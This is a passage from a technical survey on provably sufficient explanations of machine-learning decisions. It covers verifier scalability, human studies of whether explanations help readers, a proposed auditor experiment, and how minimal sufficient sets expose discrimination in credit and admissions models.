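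Minimal explanations for the German credit data are short mainly in absolute terms. They average nine of about twenty features, a larger share of the input than FAME's 224 of 784 pixels, but nine named facts about a borrower fit into a letter.

A neural network that uses the same twenty features is an intermediate case. The one-by-one procedure needs only twenty queries, so the number of features is no longer an obstacle. But each query can still be slow if the network is large, especially if the lender wants a guarantee for all applicants rather than only those similar to this one.

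### Shorter explanations with weaker guarantees

A probabilistic guarantee allows exceptions, as an Anchors rule does. The decision must stay the same with a probability of at least 1 − δ when the other features are drawn from a stated distribution. For the approved applicant (1,1,1) in the earlier example, income alone meets this standard with δ = 25% if all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, because the model approves three of the four kinds with high incomes. The explanation shrinks from two features to one, but it doesn't show that the model refuses (1,0,0). The 25% would also change if the lender had a different mix of applicants.

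Bassan, Eliav and Gur prove that finding the smallest such set is also harder than an NP-complete problem in the worst case.

A baseline guarantee is weaker still, because it involves only one alternative. The lender keeps the listed features, sets all the others to standard values and checks that the decision stays the same. For an image, the standard value might be black. The check takes one run of the model, so it works at any scale. But the provider can change the explanation by choosing a different standard applicant. Suppose the standard applicant has a low income, low debt and no membership. Income alone then explains the approval of (1,1,1), because (1,1,0) also gets the loan. If the standard applicant has high debt instead, income alone fails the check.

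Using units larger than pixels can also shorten explanations. A network could first compute a few concepts, such as whether a sign is round or has a red border, and make its decision from those alone. A verifier could then prove that two of these concepts are enough to determine the decision. But because the proof would start from the concepts, it would not guarantee that the network had detected a red border correctly, or that its "red border" unit responds only to red borders. The same problem arises if the network compares an image with stored examples, called prototypes, and the explanation lists the closest ones. For a full guarantee, the verifier would have to start its proof from the pixels.

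Bassan, Eliav and Gur train the network to output an explanation with each decision. The network gives every feature a score, and the features that score above a threshold form the explanation. During training, a second pass keeps those features and changes the others. The training penalises the network if the decision changes, and also if the explanation is long. In the strictest version, an attack program searches within a stated distance for the changes most likely to alter the decision.

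The network can then produce an explanation almost immediately, but without a proof that it is sufficient. Training only encourages sufficiency, and an attack that finds no counterexample does not show that none exists. The method also requires a new model, so it cannot explain decisions an existing model has already made.

An auditor could restore the guarantee by checking the network's proposed set with a verifier. This would take one query instead of hundreds, though that query could still be too hard to answer for a large network. If the set failed, the auditor could extend it with La Malfa and colleagues' method, which can add the fewest words needed to make an insufficient explanation sufficient.

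### What would settle the dispute over scale

Researchers in this field expect faster verifiers to make it possible to explain larger models, but the explanations would not necessarily be shorter. In FAME's experiments, the final exact step removed fewer than ten pixels on average from each network's explanations, so weak bounds were not the main reason for their size. Much smaller minimal sets might still exist. Testing pixels in a better order was enough to shorten VeriX's explanations of traffic signs by more than a third.

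The size of the smallest sufficient set is still unknown for models that people use to make important decisions. Counterexamples can put a lower limit on it without a verifier. Suppose an auditor finds 200 ways to change a decision, each by altering a separate group of features, and no two groups overlap. A sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each group, so it must have at least 200 features. Finding these changes only requires running the model, so the test could work even on a large language model.

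If researchers found limits like this for most decisions by a widely used hiring or credit model, over a domain that auditors accept, no future verifier could make those explanations short. The opposite result would be a proof that about ten features suffice for typical decisions by such a model. That proof would be convincing only if it covered a network that wasn't trained to be easy to verify and a domain wide enough to include applicants who differ in ways that matter. Nobody appears to have published either result.

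## Whether people understand and use sufficient explanations

Verifiers may become fast enough to give every applicant a short, proved explanation, but researchers rarely test whether explanations help the people who read them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 mentioned something like a user evaluation in the title or abstract, and only 128 of those, or 0.7% of all the papers, reported a study with people.

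The true share is probably higher, because the search terms included phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", a common name for such work. Suh and colleagues cite another group's survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which about one in five papers tested a method with users. Many of the tests are also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts.

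As of late 2026, no published study appears to have given people provably sufficient explanations of a machine-learning model. Researchers who compute these explanations mostly assume that shorter ones are better, which *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) calls a "widely held belief". *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) suggests that more than nine features are probably too many for people, citing a 1956 psychology paper about the limits of memory. Minimal explanations for the German credit data average nine features, so the average is just within that limit. But someone can remember nine facts about a borrower without understanding why those facts are enough to determine the decision.

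The closest evidence comes from studies of other kinds of explanation. Participants in the studies below were mostly students and paid online volunteers, and none of the studies recruited working auditors.

### Whether correct explanations help

A proof ensures that an explanation is correct. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested how much correctness helps the reader. They showed 200 graduates curves that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. In each curve, one peak (class A) or valley (class B) determined the class, but it was hidden among random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the curve that mattered, without showing which class it indicated.

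Participants practised on 20 curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. One group always saw the heatmap in the right place, while the other groups saw it shifted so that it only partly covered that place.

| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% |
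| 70% | 50 | 54.4% |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so a heatmap that was 70% correct was almost useless. In the two lowest groups, nobody got more than 75% right. The difference between 100% and 85% could be due to chance.

These results support the researchers who want proofs, because a partly wrong explanation can be almost useless to its reader. But many people did little better than guessing even with perfect heatmaps. Only 14 of the 51 in that group could say afterwards that the AI was detecting peaks and valleys, compared with 17 of the 51 who saw the slightly wrong heatmaps.

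Each participant in the experiment saw explanations that were all wrong by the same amount, whereas in real use Anchors or LIME gives a mixture of right and wrong ones. Seeing the right ones might help a reader learn the correct rule, or it might make the reader trust the wrong ones more.

### Removing and grouping details

A minimal sufficient set leaves out unnecessary features. In *The Dual Role of Abstracting over the Irrelevant in Symbolic Explanations*, Saribatur, Langer and Schmid (2026) tested a similar way of shortening explanations on 99 people, who learned to classify flowers, mushrooms and cacti from written descriptions. For each kind, participants read why two examples belonged to a class such as slow-growing cacti. They then classified six new examples without explanations.

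One group read the full logical explanation. Others read versions that left out irrelevant details, grouped equivalent ones (such as "water or mud" for a flower's habitat), or did both. People who read grouped details classified the new examples more accurately than those who read the full explanation. Leaving out details did not significantly improve accuracy.

Saribatur and colleagues conclude that removing details from explanations reduces effort, but the evidence for this is indirect. Only participants whose explanations combined removal with grouping of details answered significantly faster than those given full explanations. They were also faster than participants given grouping alone, which suggests that removal helped. Just 15 people were given removal alone, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. Neither removal nor grouping made people more confident.

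The researchers treated a detail as irrelevant if dropping it did not change the classification of any example in the experiment. In one of their illustrations, every flower has spiky leaves, so the explanation can omit the spikes even though the underlying rule requires them. A verifier would omit them too if its domain contained only those flowers. The shorter explanation would then mislead anyone who later met a flower with smooth leaves.

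PyXAI's developers prefer conditions to exact values, and the benefit of grouping gives some support to that preference. A lender could similarly give an applicant a range of incomes instead of her exact income, if the verifier had proved that the decision holds for the whole range.

*In the Heart of the Beholder* (Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of explaining why a conclusion does *not* follow. Suppose a database lists only vegetarian ingredients for a Margherita pizza. It does not follow that the pizza is vegetarian, because it might have unlisted ingredients. A counterexample would describe a Margherita with ham. An explanation by "abduction" would supply the missing statement, that the pizza has no other ingredients. This differs from an abductive explanation of a model's decision, which identifies features to hold fixed rather than a statement to add.

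The researchers gave 63 computer science students one of these explanations or none, then asked them which of several similar conclusions followed. Average scores out of 24 were 21.2 without an explanation, 21.5 with counterexamples and 20.8 with abduction, and the differences were not significant. The tasks were too easy to reveal much, and the study had fewer students than the 158 planned.

They also interviewed 18 users of a program for editing such databases. Sixteen preferred abduction to no help, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no help. Ten preferred abduction to counterexamples, and six preferred counterexamples. However, liking an explanation is weak evidence that it works, as a test of Anchors showed more directly.

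### Predicting what a model will do

Of the explanations researchers have tested on people, Anchors rules are the closest to sufficient sets. In 2018, the inventors of Anchors reported that the rules let people predict a model's decisions on new cases with higher precision and less effort than they could with LIME or no explanation. Dorsch and Moll (2024), in *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, add that people who saw the rules reported more confidence. They think if-then rules work well because people already reason in that form.

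In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) found no clear benefit from Anchors. They collected 2,166 predictions from 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models judged whether film reviews were positive and whether people in the Adult data earned more than $50,000.

In one test, students studied examples with explanations and then predicted the model's output for new cases. In the other, they saw an input with its output and explanation, then predicted what the model would do with an altered version of that input. Students had already made the same predictions without explanations, so the researchers could measure the change.

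| Explanation | Change in accuracy, film reviews | Change in accuracy, income data |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | +1.7 points (± 9.4) | +5.0 points (± 8.6) |
| LIME | +1.0 points (± 9.6) | +11.3 points (± 8.8) |

The brackets give 95% margins of error. Only LIME's gain on the income data was statistically significant. The margins are wide, though, so Anchors could have helped by more than ten points on the income data without the experiment detecting it.

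The two studies scored people differently. Hase and Bansal made students predict the model's output for every case, while the 2018 study let people decline to predict. An Anchors rule applies to few cases but is usually right about them, so it looks better when people can skip the rest. Hase and Bansal also chose as many cases that the model got right as cases it got wrong, so students could not do well just by working out the true answer.

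One of their examples shows the problem with requiring students to answer every time. A network rated a review positive, and Anchors gave the single word "bittersweet" as the reason. An altered version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and made other changes, and the network rated it negative. The rule covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it didn't help students with the altered version.

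A proof that the explanation was sufficient would not have helped either. In the lender example, {I, D} explains the approval of (1,1,1), but of the seven other kinds of applicant, it settles the decision only for (1,1,0). Someone who understood the explanation perfectly would still have to guess about the other six. This is a serious limitation for an auditor who wants to know how the lender treats other applicants, though it matters little to one who is checking why the lender approved (1,1,1).

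Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. They found no evidence that students who gave an explanation a higher rating made better predictions with it. An auditor's satisfaction with an explanation may therefore be a poor guide to whether it helped.

### Pixels that mean nothing to people

An explanation can be short and correct but still mean nothing to the reader. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, looked for the pixels that networks needed to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs. They kept 5% of each image, or about 51 pixels, and replaced the rest with a neutral value. The networks classified 92% to 95% of these images correctly, about as many as with the whole photographs.

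Four people who tried to classify images showing only 5% of their pixels got 19.2% right on average. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, and people recognise about 94% of the full images. The four participants' accuracy rose steadily as they were shown more pixels.

Carter and colleagues trained new networks only on such 5% images, and these networks did almost as well on other 5% images as ordinary networks do on whole ones. The photographs therefore contain reliable patterns that people cannot see. But a network trained on whole images often could not use the pixels that mattered to another. When the researchers gave one network's 5% images to other networks, including one of the same design, accuracy fell from 94.8% to between 26% and 29%.

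These sets are not provably sufficient, because Carter and colleagues tried only one replacement value for the missing pixels. A provably sufficient set usually contains many more pixels, so people might recognise more of the picture, but a verifier does not check whether they would. Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that methods for finding sufficient sets often return sets that do not match human intuition.

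A strange explanation can still be useful to an auditor. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Carter and colleagues found that a network could recognise a pizza mainly from the plate and table, a giant panda from bamboo, and a traffic light from the sky. They also cite a cancer detector that relied on the rulers dermatologists had included in images when they already suspected cancer. If an explanation highlighted the ruler, a patient would learn nothing about her skin, but an auditor would learn that the detector might fail in a clinic that used rulers differently.

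Carter and colleagues therefore argue that a faithful method should return nonsense when the model relies on nonsense. A method designed to give explanations people find sensible could hide the fault. Auditors also have an easier task than the four participants, who had to name the object from the remaining pixels alone. An auditor can see those pixels marked on the original photograph and notice that they lie on the sky.

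The number of pixels in an explanation is a less reliable warning that the classification is wrong. Carter and colleagues found larger sets for correctly classified images than for misclassified ones, while Wu and colleagues found the opposite for proved explanations of digits. The two groups defined sufficiency differently, so an auditor would have to learn what a large explanation means for each method.

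### Noticing bias

Tables of named features avoid much of this difficulty, but a reader can know what every feature means and still miss its significance. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 350 online participants to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. Each participant also saw a prediction from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased against women. Some models used gender, a protected feature, while others used the applicant's university, which was a proxy for gender because some of the universities were women's colleges.

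In each round, participants judged five men and five women. The model predicted that three of the men and two of the women would repay on time. Some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each feature contributed to the prediction.

The chart made people more likely to call the model unfair when it included gender, but had no significant effect on their view of the model when it included university instead. In both cases, people who saw the chart accepted fewer women than those who didn't see it, but about as many men. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have helped people rationalise the model's unfair predictions.

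After the first round, the researchers told everyone that the model was biased. They also told some of the people who saw universities how strongly each university was associated with women or men. Learning both facts made people more likely to notice the unfairness, even without charts, but people without charts did not make significantly fairer decisions. Among people with charts, the disclosures also led to fairer decisions about women.

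These charts showed contributions, not sufficient sets, but a set that listed a women's college could cause the same difficulty. Readers would have to know that the college admitted only women, and think of that while reading the explanation. An auditor would probably do better than these participants, who were making loan decisions and heard nothing about fairness until after the first round. Even so, the experiment is a reason to give auditors a list of likely proxies along with the explanations.

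### Whether a guarantee invites overtrust

If a lender calls an explanation "guaranteed", an applicant could take that to mean that the decision is right or the model is fair, but the proof establishes neither. Participants in the experiments described here were never told that an explanation was guaranteed, so the experiments cannot show what effect the word has.

People can draw false conclusions from true explanations. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) gave 200 people accurate explanations of two simple models, a decision tree and a weighted sum of features. For each explanation, participants judged one statement about information it contained and one about information it did not. For example, a list of changes that would reverse a decision does not show which feature matters most to the model.

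People best understood scores for each feature's importance and pictures of where the model's decision changes, but these explanations also misled them most often. People who read too much into an explanation tended to be overconfident, while those who recognised its limits were less confident.

All these explanations were faithful to the model, so a proof would not have prevented the mistakes. The set {I, D} is at least as easy to read as a chart of importance scores, and the applicant could misread it too. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits. The lender could add that the explanation does not show what would have happened if her income or debt had been different.

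People also respond to statements about certainty. Dorsch and Moll describe an experiment in which participants were better at judging when to follow a model's advice if they knew how confident the model was. Charts of feature contributions helped less. Confidence is useful because a model is usually wrong more often when its confidence is low. A proof of sufficiency is just as valid for a wrong decision as for a right one, so anyone who mistook the guarantee for confidence would trust right and wrong decisions equally.

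Baer and colleagues cite some studies in which explanations increased trust even when wrong, and others in which nonsensical explanations reduced it. In their own experiment, people's ratings of the explanations, including how well they felt they understood, matched their performance only when the heatmaps were fully correct. This exploratory result suggests that guaranteed explanations could help readers judge their own understanding.

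### An experiment with auditors

A direct test would compare auditors who receive guaranteed explanations, heuristic explanations or none. The participants should check lending or hiring models for a living. Each would examine eight lending models with about twenty named features, small enough for a complete verifier to handle.

The researchers would plant a fault in four of the models. One could use the applicant's sex, another could use postcode as a proxy for ethnicity, and a third could ignore debt for a small group of applicants. The fourth could rely on a code that staff enter only after deciding on the loan. The other four would have no planted fault, so that an auditor couldn't get a perfect score by rejecting every model.

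All the auditors would have the same amount of time and could submit made-up applicants, so that those without explanations have a fair chance. The heuristic explanations should be Anchors rules, which look like sufficient sets, so that any difference in results between the two would come mainly from the guarantee rather than the format. The researchers should keep any Anchors rules that are wrong. They should also randomise the order in which the verifier tries to drop features, since the order affects which set it returns.

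A test for overtrust would give half of the auditors with each kind of explanation a short, accurate note about its reliability. In the note for a sufficient set, they would read that a program had proved that the explanation holds for every possible applicant. All the auditors would then answer questions that cannot be answered from the explanation, such as whether the applicant would still have got her loan with more debt, and state how sure they were. They could also choose "cannot tell". If the note about the proof led auditors to give confident wrong answers more often, the guarantee would be causing overtrust.

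The main results would be the share of faults that auditors found and the number of sound models they wrongly rejected. Suppose auditors without explanations find half of the faults, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 65%. At the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, they would need about 170 judgments of faulty models per group if the judgments were independent. But each auditor's four judgments will probably be correlated. A modest correlation of 0.2 would raise the number to about 270, or roughly 70 auditors per group and 210 in all. The test for overtrust might need more auditors.

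Recruitment would be difficult. Borgwardt and colleagues wanted 158 students but recruited only 63 from a lecture that 447 attended. They recommend a pilot study to make sure the tasks are neither too easy nor too hard, and supervised sessions so that researchers can spot misunderstandings.

If guaranteed explanations helped auditors find more faults than Anchors rules did, without leading them to reject more sound models, that would be the first direct evidence that proofs help people audit. If both kinds of explanation helped equally, the benefit would probably come from the if-then format, and the proof would matter mainly when somebody disputed an explanation. If auditors did just as well without any explanation, that would support Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the model directly.

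## What a sufficient explanation reveals about discrimination

Researchers can prove in advance what an auditor will learn from a sufficient set about one kind of fault, a model's dependence on a protected feature. A decision is biased if changing only protected features would alter it. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, Darwiche and Hirth (2020) prove that a decision is biased exactly when every one of its minimal sufficient sets contains a protected feature. The model is biased exactly when at least one of its decisions has a minimal sufficient set that contains a protected feature.

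### Biased decisions and biased models

The table gives all the minimal sets for each of the eight kinds of applicant under the lender's rule, I AND (D OR P).

| Applicant (I, D, P) | Decision | Minimal sufficient sets | Is the decision biased? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | approve | {I, D} and {I, P} | no |
| (1,1,0) | approve | {I, D} | no |
| (1,0,1) | approve | {I, P} | yes |
| (1,0,0) | refuse | {D, P} | yes |
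| (0,0,0) | refuse | {I} and {D, P} | no |
| (0,1,1), (0,1,0), (0,0,1) | refuse | {I} | no |

The applicant (1,0,1) has only one minimal set, {I, P}, so she would have been denied the loan without her membership. The applicant (1,1,1) would have been approved anyway, but {I, P} is one of her minimal sets, which proves that the lender treats somebody else unfairly. An auditor who saw every minimal set for (1,1,0) would find no sign of the bias.

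Minimal sets expose the bias for four of the eight kinds of applicant, but for (1,1,1) and (0,0,0) this depends on which set the auditor sees. A lender that can choose would presumably show the set that does not expose the bias.

Darwiche and Hirth give a larger example in which a college should ignore whether applicants come from a rich hometown. Two applicants, Robin and Scott, both come from rich hometowns, passed the entrance exam, and have good grades and work experience. Robin is applying for the first time and has five minimal sets. Two of them omit the hometown, so the college would admit Robin from any hometown. Scott has applied before, and all four of his minimal sets include the hometown, so the college would reject him if he came from a poorer one.

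With several protected features, a test that changes one at a time can miss the bias. In another of their examples, a college admits applicants who have good grades and who also either passed the exam, are male, or come from a rich hometown. Bob is male, has good grades and comes from a rich hometown, but he failed the exam. His minimal sets are {grades, sex} and {grades, hometown}. The decision is biased because each set contains a protected feature, even though neither protected feature is in both. An auditor who changed only Bob's sex or only his hometown would still see him admitted. She would have to change both at once to see him rejected.

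### What one minimal set proves

Suppose S is a minimal sufficient set for the decision on x, and S contains P. An auditor can then derive a biased pair in four steps:

1. Because S is minimal, it stops being sufficient without P. Some input y therefore agrees with x on the rest of S but gets a different decision.
2. This y must differ from x on P. Otherwise it would agree with x on all of S and get the same decision.
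3. Let z be the same as y, but with P changed back to its value in x. Now z agrees with x on all of S, so it gets the same decision as x.
4. The inputs y and z differ only in P and get different decisions, so the model depends on P.

For the applicant (1,1,1) and the set {I, P}, y is (1,0,0) and z is (1,0,1). The verifier finds y when it checks whether it can drop P. If the lender gives the auditor this counterexample, she can confirm the bias with two queries. Without it, she knows that a biased pair exists but may have to search for the pair.

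The proof fails if P is unnecessary. Suppose the lender used the rule I AND D, which ignores membership. The set {I, D, P} would still be sufficient for (1,1,1), but it would not be minimal. Programs that keep a feature whenever the verifier runs out of time can return such sets, as can FAME when it runs without a complete verifier. If one of their explanations includes sex, the auditor still needs a counterexample for that feature, but she does not need to know whether the other features are necessary.

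If a sufficient set contains no protected feature, the auditor can conclude that the decision it explains is unbiased. The set does not have to be minimal, because sufficiency guarantees the same decision whatever values the protected features take. This conclusion does not extend to the model's other decisions.

The domain can also undermine this conclusion. Suppose a model codes sex as 0 or 1, and the guarantee covers only changes of up to 0.05 in each feature. Sex then never varies within the domain, so no minimal set includes it, even if the model relies on it heavily. An auditor should insist on a domain in which the protected features can take all their values.

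### Finding all the minimal sets

A decision can have exponentially many minimal sets, so listing them may be impractical. The complete reason combines them in one formula, which Darwiche and Hirth calculate from a circuit that makes the same decisions as the model. A circuit for the lender could check income, then debt, then membership:

> I AND (D OR (NOT D AND P))

Wherever the circuit branches on a feature, they add an option for cases that would pass on either branch. The lender's circuit approves high earners with low debt, and approves those with high debt if they are members. High earners who are members therefore pass on either branch, so the part in brackets becomes D OR (NOT D AND P) OR P. The added option doesn't change any decisions.

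The next step removes every option that requires a value the applicant doesn't have. The applicant (1,1,1) has low debt, so the option with NOT D is removed. This leaves I AND (D OR P), her complete reason. Without the extra option, only I AND D would remain, and the set {I, P} would be lost.

To check the decision for bias, they treat every unprotected condition in the complete reason as true. For (1,1,1), the formula is then true whatever P is, so the decision is unbiased. For (1,0,1), the complete reason is I AND P, which reduces to P. P is false for a non-member, so the decision is biased. All these calculations take time proportional to the circuit's size, even when there are exponentially many minimal sets.

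Building the circuit is the harder part. For decision trees, Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, show how a program can write a formula for the complete reason directly from the tree. They divide numbers such as income into intervals at the thresholds the tree uses. *Scaling the Explanation of Multi-Class Bayesian Network Classifiers* (2026) covers Bayesian network classifiers, which calculate the probability of each class from a network of linked variables. Researchers have also built circuits for some types of neural network, but not for large ordinary ones.

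Random forests are more relevant to lenders. In *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI*, Ji and Darwiche (2026) built circuits for forests trained on 19 public datasets. The forests had between 9 and 100 trees, each at most four tests deep. The average time to build a circuit for one class ranged from half a second to 53 minutes across the datasets. One forest of 25 trees, with 403 nodes in total, required circuits of about 2.6 million nodes.

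For 13 of the datasets, a decision had fewer than seven minimal sets on average, so an auditor could read them all. For the others, the average ranged from 29 to 761. An auditor who received one of 761 sets would see very little of the complete reason. If that set contained no protected feature, she still could not tell whether any of the other 760 did.

### How many queries an audit needs

An auditor who cannot see the model has to look for bias by submitting made-up applicants. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) calculates how much explanations reduce the number of queries needed. It assumes that the auditor knows the type of model and that the provider truthfully returns a decision and an explanation for each query. The auditor must find out whether changing one chosen feature ever changes a decision. If that feature is the only protected one, this is the same as Darwiche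 and Hirth's test for a biased model.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applicants who differ only in the chosen feature. If 1% of these pairs get different decisions, she needs about 300 pairs, or 600 queries, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The table compares this with the worst-case results for three kinds of explanation.

| Model | Explanation | Queries needed |
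|---|---|---|
| any | none | O((1/ε) log(1/δ)) |
| linear | nearest counterfactual | 1 |
| linear | anchor | O(d log(2C/ε)) |
| decision tree | path through the tree | O(V) |

Here ε is the share of biased pairs above which the auditor must detect the bias, and δ is the chance she accepts of missing it. The model has d features, C is a constant that depends on d, and V is the number of nodes in the tree. The notation O(...) means the number of queries grows no faster than the expression in brackets.

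A linear model compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The nearest counterfactual is the closest input that gets a different decision, and the shortest way to cross the threshold is to change each feature in proportion to its weight. The counterfactual therefore leaves the chosen feature unchanged only if its weight is zero, in which case the feature can never affect a decision. So the auditor can learn whether the feature matters from a single query about any applicant.

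This result requires features that can take any value. Suppose a lender gives 3 points for high income, 2 for low debt, 1 for a steady job and 1 for membership, and approves anyone with at least 4. An applicant with only high income and a steady job has exactly 4 points. The nearest refused applicants each lack one of these, so neither counterfactual would show that membership also earns a point.

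In this analysis, an anchor is a region around the input where the model always makes the same decision. Yadav and colleagues found that in the worst case, an auditor learns no more from the anchor than from the decision alone. She then has to estimate the linear model's weights from her queries, and needs about as many as she would without explanations.

Their worst case is rather artificial. They set a linear model's threshold at zero and let the anchor contain only multiples of the input, such as one with every feature doubled. Such a model always treats these inputs alike, so the auditor learns nothing new from the anchor. An actual Anchors rule sets a separate condition on each feature and usually could not describe such a region. But a rule that covered only a tiny region around the applicant would be almost as uninformative.

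On the Adult data, more typical explanations, called anchors, more than halved the number of queries needed to estimate a linear model's weights to a given accuracy. However, the researchers simulated these anchors by drawing a box of fixed size around each input and giving the auditing program up to 30 points from the box that had the same decision as the input. The experiment shows the value of labelled examples that need no extra queries, but not how well the Anchors program's own rules would work.

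The results for decision trees are more direct. The chosen feature was sex in the income and credit datasets, and wilderness area type in a forest cover dataset.

| Dataset and tree depth | Nodes | Nodes that test the feature | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 9 | 188 | 3 | 11 | 248 |
| Adult, 15 | 1,158 | 31 | 10 | 160 |
| Credit default, 9 | 234 | 3 | 17 | 176 |
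| Credit default, 15 | 1,030 | 20 | 54 | 905 |
| Forest cover, 15 | 4,196 | 57 | 2 | 9 |

The auditing program stops as soon as it receives a path that tests the chosen feature, such as sex. But a tree can test sex and then make the same decision for men and women, so the path does not prove that sex matters. Some of the query counts may therefore be too low. A minimal sufficient set of features that included sex would prove that it matters.

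### Minimal sets instead of anchors

A provider can make an anchor's region as small as it likes, but a minimal sufficient set cannot include any unnecessary feature. This difference matters a lot for linear models whose features can take any value. If a feature with a nonzero weight were free to vary, a large enough change in it would reverse the decision. A minimal sufficient set therefore contains exactly the features with nonzero weights, and an auditor can learn from one such set exactly which features matter. In the setting of *XAudit*, this makes it as good as a counterfactual, and the discouraging result for anchors does not apply.

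The advantage shrinks when features are limited to certain values, as they are in practice. In the points example, an applicant with all four features has the minimal sets {income, debt}, {income, job}, {income, membership} and {debt, job, membership}. An auditor can tell that membership matters from the complete reason, but not from {income, debt} alone.

Complete reasons can expose bias that random testing would almost never find. Suppose a lender approves all high earners, but approves a low earner only if she belongs to a certain group and has one particular combination of 20 other yes/no features. If all combinations of features are equally common, only about one in 2.1 million pairs of applicants who differ only in group membership would get different decisions. An auditor would need to test roughly 6.3 million random pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. But for every low earner outside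 the group, low income and non-membership together form a minimal set of features that guarantees refusal. These applicants make up a quarter of the total, so the auditor would have the same chance of finding the bias by checking the complete reasons for 11 randomly chosen decisions.

In other models, complete reasons hardly help. Suppose a lender approves applicants with an odd number of "yes" answers to 20 questions, except that for one combination of answers it approves only members. A minimal set can leave out at most one of the 20 answers, and only when the applicant's answers are within one change of that combination. Of the roughly 2.1 million possible applicants, only 22 have a minimal set that includes membership, so an auditor would be very unlikely to submit one of them.

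No lender would use such a rule, but it shows that minimal sets are not guaranteed to reduce the number of queries an audit needs. The benefit depends on how the model combines its features and on whether the provider answers honestly. If a provider might lie, Yadav and colleagues recommend testing random pairs, because checking the provider's anchors could take more queries than the anchors save.

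### Checking the model directly

An authority that has the model can use a verifier to search directly for a biased pair. The verifier gives two copies of the model the same unprotected features, allows the protected features to differ, and searches for a case in which the two copies give different decisions.

*Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (Cooper and Bousdira, 2026) compares this check with two tests based on explanations. The first test requires every decision to have at least one minimal explanation without protected features. The second requires all minimal explanations of every decision to omit them. The paper proves that the check and both tests give the same verdict if no rule links protected features to unprotected ones.

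The direct check can still take exponentially long in the worst case, but it needs only one solver call if the solver can encode the model. The usual procedure for explaining a single decision takes one call per feature. For a large neural network, the direct check would probably be harder than any one of those calls, because the solver must handle two copies of the network and no applicant's values are fixed. But an auditor who only wants to know whether the model is biased has little reason to compute explanations for thousands of applicants.

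The direct check is even simpler for a single decision. If P is the only protected feature and has a yes/no value, the auditor changes it and runs the model again. With five yes/no protected features, she needs 31 runs to cover every other combination. An applicant cannot run the model, so a sufficient set without protected features is more useful to her than to the auditor. If she can check the proof, she knows that her sex or ethnicity made no difference to the decision.

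### Rules that link features

The verdicts can differ when some combinations of features are impossible. Cooper and Bousdira describe a company that lets employees work from home if they have recently taken parental leave before or after a birth, unless they work part-time and took both. The company requires women who take either leave to take both, and does not let part-time men take both. As a result, part-time women can never work from home, while part-time men who have taken one kind of leave can.

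The company's rule does not use the employee's sex, so the direct check finds no bias. But for a woman who works part-time, took both kinds of leave and was refused, the explanation is {female, part-time}. Another set, {part-time, leave before, leave after}, is also sufficient and minimal in the ordinary sense. Cooper and Bousdira reject it because the first set covers everyone it covers and others too. Without this extra condition, the company could give the second explanation, which does not mention sex.

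Checking the stricter condition takes a lot of computation because a solver has to compare each explanation with every possible rival. Cooper and Bousdira acknowledge that their tests are hard to apply in practice. They also assume that the auditor already knows the rules that link the features. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) similarly extends Darwiche and Hirth's test to proxy features.

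Impossible combinations also affect the proof from minimality. Suppose a training course is open only to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. If the verifier checks every combination, the only minimal set for an eligible person is "not employed" and "not on maternity leave", which suggests that the course discriminates over maternity leave. But only employed people can be on maternity leave, so the biased pair includes someone who cannot exist, an unemployed person on maternity leave. If the verifier excludes impossible combinations, the explanation is just "not employed".

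But excluding them can allow the input z in the proof to be impossible, which would leave the auditor with no biased pair of real people to present. She should check that both members of the pair could exist.

### Finding out where the bias is

A yes/no verdict on whether a model is biased may not help much if the model takes sex as an input, because such a model will probably treat some man and some woman differently even if they are otherwise identical. Ji and Darwiche found that in every forest they tested, changing fewer than two features on average was enough to reverse a decision. An auditor would still want to know which applicants the bias affects and how many there are.

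A single minimal set shows only part of the lender's bias. The bias affects people with high income and high debt, but {I, P} omits debt and {D, P} omits income. An auditor can combine the two sets. Suppose one letter states that high income and membership guaranteed an approval, and another states that high debt and non-membership guaranteed a refusal. If both are true, an applicant with high income and high debt will get the loan if they are a member and be refused if they are not.

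The letters could come from (1,1,1) and (0,0,0), neither of whom received a biased decision. A consumer group could therefore prove and locate the bias without querying the model. It would need two sufficient sets that lead to opposite decisions and conflict only on protected features, and it would need to know that the explanations were true. This is perhaps the clearest advantage of sufficient sets over the direct check, which requires access to the model.

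Auditors with more access can use other methods designed to locate bias. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) takes a set of people, checks whether changing their protected features would reverse each decision, and learns rules that describe where this happens. The rules identify where bias is most likely, without a guarantee. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) estimates how the gap between groups varies with features such as age or monthly income. A verifier could also keep producing biased pairs until the auditor saw a pattern.

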